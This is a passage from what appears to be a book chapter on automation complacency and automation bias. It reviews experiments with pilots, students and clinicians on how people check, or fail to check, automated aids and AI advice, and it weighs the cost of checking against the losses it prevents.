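Parasuraman and Manzey explain the decline in monitoring partly as a feedback loop, similar to what psychologists call learned carelessness. An operator skips a check, perhaps because another task is urgent. The system is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the saved effort makes the operator more likely to skip the next check. Skipped checks also leave failures undiscovered, so trust can keep growing. The loop continues until a failure has consequences that the operator cannot miss, after which trust falls and checking increases.

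A simple calculation shows how strong the loop can be. If a system is wrong with probability p on each output, and a person checks a fraction c of its outputs at random and recognises every error they check, then:

average number of outputs before the person finds an error = 1 ÷ (p × c)

If a system is wrong 1% of the time, someone who checks every output will find the first error after 100 outputs on average. Someone who checks one output in ten will need 1,000, and about ten errors will have occurred by then, including the one they find. Even the person who checks everything has about a 60% chance of finding no error in the first 50 outputs, and could easily conclude that checking is pointless.

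Several experimental results fit this account. In the 1993 experiment, the difference between the groups took about 20 minutes to appear, and the alternating system kept returning to a period of frequent failures that could interrupt the loop. Bowden and colleagues found that trust rose with time until the automation failed. The most direct support comes from Sibley and colleagues, whose participants trusted the automation less after they caught its errors but more after they missed them, because a missed error looked like another success.

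Workload may also strengthen the loop. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) raises the possibility that people under heavy load stop keeping track of how reliable a system is and fall back on their earlier judgements. An operator who judged the system reliable in a quiet period would then keep that view through a busy one, even if the system had become less reliable.

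The loop cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bowden and colleagues changed how well people monitored just by telling them what to expect, before they had seen the automation fail. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students were already slow to find the first conflict that the aid missed, about 15 minutes after they began. Some people seem to check less as soon as they receive an aid, without first seeing it succeed many times.

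### Does the first failure restore attention?

If a failure reverses the loop, people should handle a reliable system's first failure worse than later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students were significantly slower than the unaided ones only at the first failure, which seems to fit the effect. But the aided students took almost as long at the second failure, so there is little sign that the first had made them more alert.

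The 1993 experiment is harder to reconcile with a strong effect. The automation in the constant-reliability groups failed repeatedly over two hours, yet participants still missed two-thirds of the failures. Perhaps they noticed too few failures to change their habits, or perhaps the ones they noticed did not seem to matter, since missing a malfunction in a laboratory simulation does not damage a real engine.

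Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tested more directly whether people become more watchful after missing something, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. Sixty non-pilots went through the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. One group only monitored the automation, another steered while the automation controlled the speed, and the third controlled both steering and speed by hand. About ten seconds before the first touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. On the second landing, a small plane flew into the airspace above the runway. After each landing, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway, so those who had missed the truck had good reason to look harder the next time.

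| Group (20 people each) | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 17 | 9 |
| Partial automation | 10 | 7 |
| Manual control | 15 | 14 |

The fully automated group improved most and reported more mental effort on the second landing. The manual group hardly improved. Kennedy and colleagues infer that people who were only monitoring had spare attention they could redirect once they knew there was something to look for, while people flying by hand did not. If so, a reminder may help an underused operator much more than an overloaded one. A lack of spare attention would also explain why the manual group did so badly on the first landing, because taking automation away gives people more to do as well as a reason to look.

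The experiment tests the first-failure effect only indirectly, because the automation never failed. The truck and the plane were hazards it was not meant to detect, and the plane may have been easier to see. Participants could also learn what to look for from the questions afterwards, but people who miss a failure outside the laboratory seldom get such guidance. Even so, nearly half of the fully automated group missed the second hazard.

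It is also unclear how long any extra caution lasts. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) hypothesized that drivers would monitor automation more as soon as it failed, then relax slowly as it worked again. Earlier studies disagreed on whether a late failure harms trust more than an early one, perhaps partly because of how they measured trust. One gave participants a questionnaire only after they had finished using the system, when a late failure would presumably have been fresher in their minds. Monitoring can rise in response to a failure only if the person notices it, and about two-thirds of people using the near-perfect system that Sibley and colleagues tested did not notice the miss.

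## How much checking is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and trying to would waste a lot of effort. Before calling an operator complacent, one needs to know how much checking would have been enough. One way to set that standard is to weigh the time and effort a check takes against the loss it might prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. A check prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the check finds the error, so it is worth making when:

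p × q × L > c

Suppose a check costs $5 (c) and catches 80% of errors (q), and each uncaught error costs $500 (L). If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of $8 (0.02 × 0.8 × $500), which is more than it costs. If only 0.5% are wrong, it saves $2, and checking is not worth its cost. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (q × L), or 1.25%. By this standard, someone who stops checking when a system's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.5% is acting sensibly, even though one output in 200 will still be wrong.

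A good indicator changes how much checking is worthwhile. Of 10,000 outputs from the better system, 50 are wrong. Suppose an indicator flags 1,000 outputs, including 35 of the 50 errors. Then 3.5% of the flagged outputs are wrong, and checking one has an expected gain of $14. The other 9,000 outputs contain 15 errors, a rate of about 0.17%, so checking one has an expected gain of only about $0.67.

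| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 50 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Check everything | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Check flagged outputs | $5,000 | 22 | $11,000 | $16,000 |

For a user who knows the system's overall accuracy but ignores the indicator, the best option is to check nothing, which costs $9,000 more than checking the flagged outputs. So a person can correctly judge how reliable a system is and still lose money by ignoring its signals.

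The hourly chart plots on the Royal Majesty had almost no chance of revealing a GPS error, so they were worthless as a check on the receiver, however little time they took. If comparing the GPS position with the independent Loran-C system took $5 worth of an officer's time and had an 80% chance of revealing the error, then with $7 million at stake the comparison was worth making even if there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the GPS position was badly wrong.

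The rule leaves out several things. People seldom know p, and they learn little about it unless they check. Checks on a new system are worth more than the formula implies because they also show how far to trust later outputs. The formula also omits the chance that a check will lead someone to reject a correct output. And the person who does the checking often does not bear the loss, so an employee may reasonably skip checks that the employer would want.

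### How often to look at a gauge

The checking rule works for outputs that arrive one at a time, but a gauge changes continuously, so its observer has to decide how often to look. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a 1966 report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues assumed that a person can attend to only one source of information at a time. After each look, the observer grows less certain of the reading because the pointer moves and memory fades. The observer looks again when the uncertainty passes a critical level. For someone who only needs to know whether a reading is within limits, that level depends on the effort of looking and the harm from a reading outside the limits, the same trade-off as in the checking rule.

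John Senders had earlier used the sampling theorem, a result from communication engineering, to predict how often people should look at an instrument. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second (its bandwidth), anyone who samples it at least 2W times per second can reconstruct it completely. For a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.2 cycles per second, that means looking every 2.5 seconds. If the observer can read the pointer's speed as well as its position, half as many looks are enough.

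A reading also takes longer if it has to be precise. In Senders's model, the share of an observer's time that a gauge takes up is:

share of time = 2W × (K × log₂(A ÷ E) + C)

Here A is the typical size of the pointer's movements, E the error the observer can tolerate, K the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C a fixed time for each look. In an invented example, W is 0.2, A is eight times E, K is 0.1 seconds and C is 0.2 seconds. Each look then takes half a second, and the gauge takes up 20% of the observer's time. Six such gauges would need 120%, so even a perfect observer could not keep up. With fewer gauges, the observer might have enough time overall, but two gauges could still need attention at the same moment. One would have to wait, and the observer might miss something on it.

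*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the theory. In the first experiment, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Films of their eyes showed that they looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, where W is the pointer's bandwidth. This was fairly close to the predicted 2W. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, and the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest pointer about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest only half as often as it requires. Bandwidth and looking were almost perfectly correlated in both cases (0.98 and 0.99), so a high correlation does not show that people look as often as they should.

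Another problem with using 2W as the standard is that the theorem is about reconstructing a whole signal, while most people who watch gauges only want to know whether something has gone out of limits. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that participants in the first experiment had also been watching only for out-of-limits readings. They explained that the prediction had still worked because all the signals were equally strong and the same size of deviation mattered on each. When gauges differ in these respects, the best rate of looking need not be proportional to bandwidth.

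Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and found much the same rates of looking as Senders. They also recorded where the pointers were at each moment, which Senders could not do. The students did not look at fixed intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. Later models of attention add how much a signal stands out and how much effort it takes to look at it. The students still pressed the key within half a second for only about half the threshold crossings, although they had nothing else to do.

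### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning to criticise research on complacency. They argued that someone who divides attention as well as possible among several tasks will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not show that the operator looked too rarely. Looking less often at a reliable system is not a mistake if other tasks need the attention more. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that the operator looked less often. Most studies had not done this. The 1993 experiment with the automated engine monitor, for instance, recorded how many failures people caught but not where they looked.

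*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to supply the missing standard with a model that scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks is automated. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. This is consistent with the checking rule, which depends on p but can give the same answer for very different values of p. In the example above, a person should check every output whether 2% or 20% of them are wrong.

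When the modellers applied their standard to published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. So although these participants fell short of the ideal, Moray and Inagaki were right that poor detection alone is weak evidence of complacency.

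### Measuring checks directly

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to meeting the objection by measuring people's checks as well as their errors. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system, which ran by itself until a fault occurred. An automated aid then diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers defined which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, so they could calculate what share of those readings each participant had looked at, whether or not the aid was right.

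Some participants had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training. Every group checked fewer readings than full verification required, but these participants came closer. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it (a commission error), and they tended to be the ones who had checked least.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), repeated the test with 88 engineering students who had all shown they could diagnose the faults by hand. The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, so the computer logged every check. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to always verify its diagnoses. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It later gave every student a wrong one, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

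Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others looked at 92.0%. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but the extra checking lasted throughout the session.

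These results also don't support the idea that people gradually learn to be careless, with each correct diagnosis encouraging them to check less. Students who saw 20 correct diagnoses made no more commission errors than those who saw five, and checking did not decline significantly during the two-hour session. The difference that did appear came from a single failure. Perhaps two hours was too short for carelessness to develop, or perhaps the warning to verify everything kept the students careful.

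People who have experienced one kind of failure do not necessarily check better for other kinds. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 participants either experienced missed alarms in training or were only told that failures might occur. The first group watched the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors. They seem to have raised their estimate of p in the checking rule only for the function they had seen fail. Leaving people more of the work may not solve the problem either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that took over different amounts of the task and found complacency with all of them.

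These experiments show that people skipped readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. They do not quite show that people checked less than they should, which is what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because full verification may take more effort than it is worth. The students had two other tasks, and the only consequences of following a wrong diagnosis were that an alarm stayed on and they had to control the affected part by hand until they found the right repair.

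But the effort of checking is not a very convincing excuse in the 2010 experiment. Students who checked more did not take significantly longer to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, so the additional readings probably took little effort. The students had also been told explicitly to verify every diagnosis, so some of them fell short of a standard they knew about and could have met with little effort. Whether operators elsewhere check too little depends on their own values of p, q, L and c, which few studies have measured.

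A person can look at all the readings and still miss the error. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. So q can be well below 1 even for a complete check, and counting the readings someone opened can overstate how well they verified an output.

### Is complacency a folk concept?

Some critics doubt that complacency is a scientific concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, a familiar idea that sounds like an explanation but explains nothing. They objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the idea down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. All three objections apply when an investigator says that a crew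 missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on what people do and rely less on states of mind they can only infer.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supported situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust as concepts, and that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings. Their reply shows that concepts about the mind can be scientific, but it does not settle whether complacency is a scientific concept.

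*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) says the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique of situation awareness. It accuses de Winter and Eisma, two of the three researchers who repeated Senders's experiment, of cherry-picking evidence when they cited the critique in 2024.

On complacency, the life-support experiments answer the charges better than the reply does. In them, complacency is the share of necessary readings that a person does not look at, which researchers can measure even when nothing goes wrong. The measure could have shown no complacency, so the claim that people are complacent could have been disproved. It also measures what people do, much as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. The first two charges therefore do not apply to these experiments.

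The third charge still holds outside the laboratory. Accident investigators seldom have a list of the readings a crew needed or a log of the ones it looked at. They can compare the crew's conduct with an established rule, as the NTSB did with the officers of the Royal Majesty. But even a crew that clearly fell short of the rule may have been overworked, badly trained or misled by a display. Investigators who call the crew complacent still have to find out why it did not check.

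### Costs and benefits for users of AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to people who take advice from AI. They treated over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the advice easier to check, or when a correct answer earned them more money. In the checking rule, the easier check lowers c and the larger payment raises L.

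In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin review later studies of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI system, and reach a similar view of the effort of checking. Features that make an answer easier to check, such as links to sources, reduce reliance on wrong answers more consistently than general warnings do. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

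The rule may explain why general warnings do so little. A notice that the system can make mistakes doesn't make any answer easier to check, and it gives the user no reason to check one answer rather than another. A description of where the system tends to fail works more like the indicator in the example, because it identifies answers with a higher p. In one study in the review, such descriptions helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

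But few of these experiments measured checking itself. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examined reliance, but only six examined verification. Their table lists the maze experiment under reliance alone, so even the study that set out the cost-benefit argument inferred people's checking from whether they accepted wrong advice. Moray and Inagaki made the same complaint about research on complacency. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, which matters because a user who consults a poor source incurs c but has only a low q.

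Some checks are clearly worth the time, even without an experiment to show it. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations, treating the filings as failures of professional verification. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and will nearly always reveal if it was invented. Because an invented citation could damage the client's case and the lawyer's reputation, lawyers should check every citation, even if the AI system very rarely invents one.

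## Following wrong advice when the evidence against it is in view

Invented citations get into court filings because nobody looks them up, but people also follow wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them and takes only a glance to find. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied such errors with NASA in the 1990s, introduced the term "automation bias" for their cause. Much of their work was with airline pilots, whose aircraft were being fitted with computers that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do.

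### Shutting down the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had airline crews in a flight simulator decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. Of the crews with an electronic checklist that ticked off completed items automatically, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

These percentages probably describe very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) appears to describe the same simulation, in which twelve crews used either paper or one of two electronic checklists. If four crews used each kind, the percentages correspond to three crews making the error with the automatic checklist and one with paper, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

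A later experiment gave a clearer result. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated trips, during which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. A real fire would have produced other signs, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five of them during preparation, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

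The pilots knew the right rule but had not applied it. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Sixty-seven percent of the pilots also remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect. She suggests that experience can make it worse, because an experienced pilot has a firm idea of what an engine fire looks like. We cannot tell from the questionnaire whether the pilots misread their instruments at the time or filled in the missing signs later to make sense of what they had done. Either way, a crew's sincere account of what it checked is weak evidence that it checked. The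 chief officer of the Royal Majesty testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C. He may have had a memory of this kind, though he may also have been protecting himself.

### An aid that was less reliable than the gauges

Pilots have to weigh several imperfect instruments, so it can be hard to say which one they should have believed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) avoided this problem by telling participants that the gauges were always right. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew eight simulated trips of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

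Half of the students also had an aid in one corner of the screen that announced events and showed what to do about them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
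|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce (omission errors), while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

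Any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing one of the six unannounced events, whereas the 88 ordinary events required a correct response. This difference in scoring may partly explain why the unaided students did so much better on the six than on the 88. It does not explain why the aided students missed so many more of the six, because the same lenient rule applied to both groups.

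The aid still helped students handle about five more events correctly than the unaided group. But the aided group averaged almost exactly 88, the score a student would get by obeying every instruction and never looking at a gauge. If they had used the aid's help on ordinary events and matched the unaided group on the other 12, they would have scored about 95.

### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

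Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes. First, people save mental effort where they can, and following an instruction on a screen is easier than scanning the gauges and working out what they mean. Second, people tend to obey authorities and may treat a computer as one because they think it knows more than they do. Third, people try less hard when they share a task. They clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and in one experiment, people who watched for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. Operators may also try less hard if they regard the computer as a member of the team.

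The students' questionnaires give some support to shared responsibility as an explanation. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, as did those who thought it had made their responses more accurate. The correlations were .44 for omission errors and between .59 and .66 for commission errors. However, the students answered after the session, and someone who had followed the aid throughout might well decide only then that it had been responsible for the task.

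Authority is a less well-supported explanation, at least if it means believing that the computer knows best. All the aided students correctly remembered that the gauges were accurate, and they underestimated the aid, judging on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. They followed the aid even though they knew the gauges beside it were more reliable. Their opinion of the aid still made some difference, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer commission errors (r = −.44). Skitka's figures do not support the opposite interpretation in her commentary, that the students with the most faith in the aid made the fewest errors.

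Skitka then tested directly whether people prefer a computer's information to a gauge's. Seventy students read about an aircraft with engine trouble in which the computer recommended shutting down one engine and the gauges pointed to the other. They made 18 choices between the two, with each source described as right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. Each choice scored +1 for following the computer or −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about an overheating car gave an average of −0.01.

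Individual students did lean toward one source or the other, and their scores clustered around −.33 and +.33. Six of the 18 choices were between equally reliable sources. Someone who followed the more reliable source whenever there was one, and the computer in every tie, would score exactly +.33. So the clusters probably consist largely of people who responded rationally to differences in reliability and broke ties consistently.

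Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and give it too little weight. The scenario results are evidence against a general preference for computers. But the scenarios presented both sources side by side with percentages, which encouraged participants to calculate, and participants were not flying while they answered.

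*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a readiness to accept plausible advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

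There is better evidence that people check less to save effort. In the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used, students looked at 97.6% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis. When they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair were the most likely to skip these interventions. Time pressure has a similar effect on pilots. In an experiment Mosier describes, pilots took longer and checked more when they met conflicting information. When they had to decide quickly, they searched much less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also names people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

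A simpler explanation for some commission errors is that people may have preferred acting to doing nothing. In most of the early experiments, the computer recommended an action when the instruments indicated that none was needed. That preference cannot explain the errors in the life-support experiments, where both the right and the wrong diagnosis called for a repair.

### Advice on what to do, and silence as advice

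Wrong advice does more damage when it recommends an action than when it only describes the situation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with pilots who encountered icing in a simulator. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can produce similar problems but require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses them can make things worse. The study compared an aid that only identified where the ice was with one that also recommended a response.

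As Manzey and colleagues summarise the results, both aids greatly increased correct decisions when their information was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response. The pilots could feel that the advice did not match the way the aircraft was handling, but they followed it anyway. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in military command decisions, where accuracy fell most when a faulty aid recommended a single best option.

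The comparison with unaided pilots shows that wrong advice made pilots less able to use the available evidence than they would have been with no advice.

People can also treat the absence of an alert as advice. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied readers of mammograms who used software that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers the software failed to mark, readers who used it found 21%, while readers who worked without it found 46%. These cancers were difficult to find even without the software, but both groups saw the same images, so the readers with the software probably took unmarked areas to be healthy.

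### Three ways to make the same error

Manzey and colleagues used the life-support simulation to find out what people do before they accept a wrong diagnosis. The simulation records whether people check the evidence first, whereas a student's wrong button press doesn't show whether he looked at the gauge.

In their first experiment, 42 students worked with an automated aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other 11 accepted it even though they had opened every reading that contradicted it.

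The time students spent on the readings suggests why. Those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, though they would probably have hesitated if they had seen the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. The experimenters concluded that most of these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, much as people can miss an object they are looking straight at when their attention is elsewhere.

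Average reading times cannot show what any one student was thinking, so the researchers questioned the students directly. In the second experiment, the test with 88 students described in the previous section, they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to name the diagnosis, list the readings he had opened and explain how they related to one another. The researchers compared these answers with the log of clicks to sort the 11 commission errors into three kinds.

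| How the error happened | Readings opened | What the student could report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Not all that were needed | Not relevant | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | All that were needed | Could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting | All that were needed | Reported the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students who had opened the readings without taking them in said that the flow of nitrogen was normal. It was much lower than normal, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. The fourth could not recall how two readings he had opened were related. The student who had discounted the evidence could not give a clear reason for doing so. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had opened.

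These answers have the same weakness as the pilots' memories of the fire. A student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly, dismissed it, and then misremembered it as normal because he had just decided the diagnosis was right. Stopping the simulation immediately left little time for this but did not rule it out. The reading times from the first experiment make this explanation less likely, because dismissing a contradiction should take longer than failing to notice it. The two methods support each other, although the second rests on only five people who had made a complete check.

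The mix of causes also varies between experiments. In the earlier life-support experiments by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not verified it fully, whereas in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment most had. Across the experiments, few people knowingly overrode the evidence, which is also what Skitka inferred from her scenarios. But her explanation, that people do not look, does not account for those who verified the diagnosis fully and still accepted it.

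Pilots can also look at a display without taking in what it shows. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), pilots looked at the display showing the flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, explain that pilots usually have a strong expectation of what an instrument will show. This expectation speeds up reading and normally helps them notice a value that is out of place. When it doesn't, they see the value they expected. People who rely on their own judgement in this way trust their own idea of what the system is doing, and that trust can persist even when they look directly at evidence against it.

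### Clinicians who receive wrong advice from AI

Researchers now test these findings on AI systems mainly in medicine. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an often-cited experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

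| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm because it is measured from accuracy with correct suggestions, which presumably raised the figures in the middle column. Some of the less experienced radiologists would also have got some of these mammograms wrong on their own.

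The same problem affects a 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the participants had completed training in using AI and evaluating its output. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, lists an enrolment of 44. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of them had access to suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. According to the registry MedPath, these errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

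The physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, and the others 84.9%, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points. The newsletter calls the result a 14-point reduction from exposure to AI, but the two averages differ by 11.6 points, so the 14 may be a statistically adjusted figure. Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, even when they have learned to evaluate them. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

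Researchers also need to know how clinicians do without advice to tell whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. This agrees with what Sarter and Schroeder found in pilots.

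It may be the same study as one by Küper and colleagues (2025), which also had 223 participants, all dermatologists. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on the AI overall and mostly trusted their own judgement. If these are two accounts of one study, even clinicians who mostly ignore an AI can become less accurate when its advice is wrong.

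In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment published in October 2026, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they received, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. So they had some sense of which advice was doubtful but often did not act on it, like the pilots who knew that a fire message alone was not enough. The nurses may have deferred so much more than the dermatologists because the dermatologists were specialists looking at images in their own field, while the nurses were judging short primary-care cases.

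The effect was small in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology. AI advice improved performance overall, and automation bias, strictly defined, occurred in only about 7% of cases. The experiment counted an error as automation bias if the participant accepted wrong advice and would probably not have made the error without it. Such a strict definition tends to give low figures. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, contrary to what the effort explanation predicts, but it seemed to make them more severe. With so few errors to compare, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on their frequency.

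Some clinical decisions also differ from the laboratory tasks in a way that makes it unfair to blame bias every time someone accepts wrong advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, published in October 2026, analyses complete responses from 228 physicians who chose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician had AI advice on all but one case.

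 On the cases without advice, they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

The AI system in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* was also weaker on complex cases, where the physicians most needed help. Skitka's students could check gauges that were always right, but a physician treating sepsis has no equivalent, and there may be no single sign that clearly contradicts wrong advice.

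Evidence against an AI system's judgement can also build up over many patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a medicine. The classification was wrong, because the medicine worked equally well for both groups. The physicians had difficulty learning this, even though they could have learned it from the feedback they received. In the first of the two experiments, the medicine was only moderately effective, so no single patient's result could show that the classification was wrong. Physicians had to compare results across patients, which takes more effort than reading a gauge.

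## Why people judge by what they see happening and not by the indicator

People mostly judge an automated system by its results. Pilots watch the aircraft's speed and altitude, and bank customers look at the web page, because they care about these things and know how to read them. An indicator shows something less direct, such as which mode the autopilot is in or who runs the website. It usually matches what people already believe, so they seldom lose anything by ignoring it. But an autopilot can be in the wrong mode for some time before the aircraft does anything unusual, and a forged web page can look exactly like the real one, so the indicator may be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

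### The mode display in an airliner

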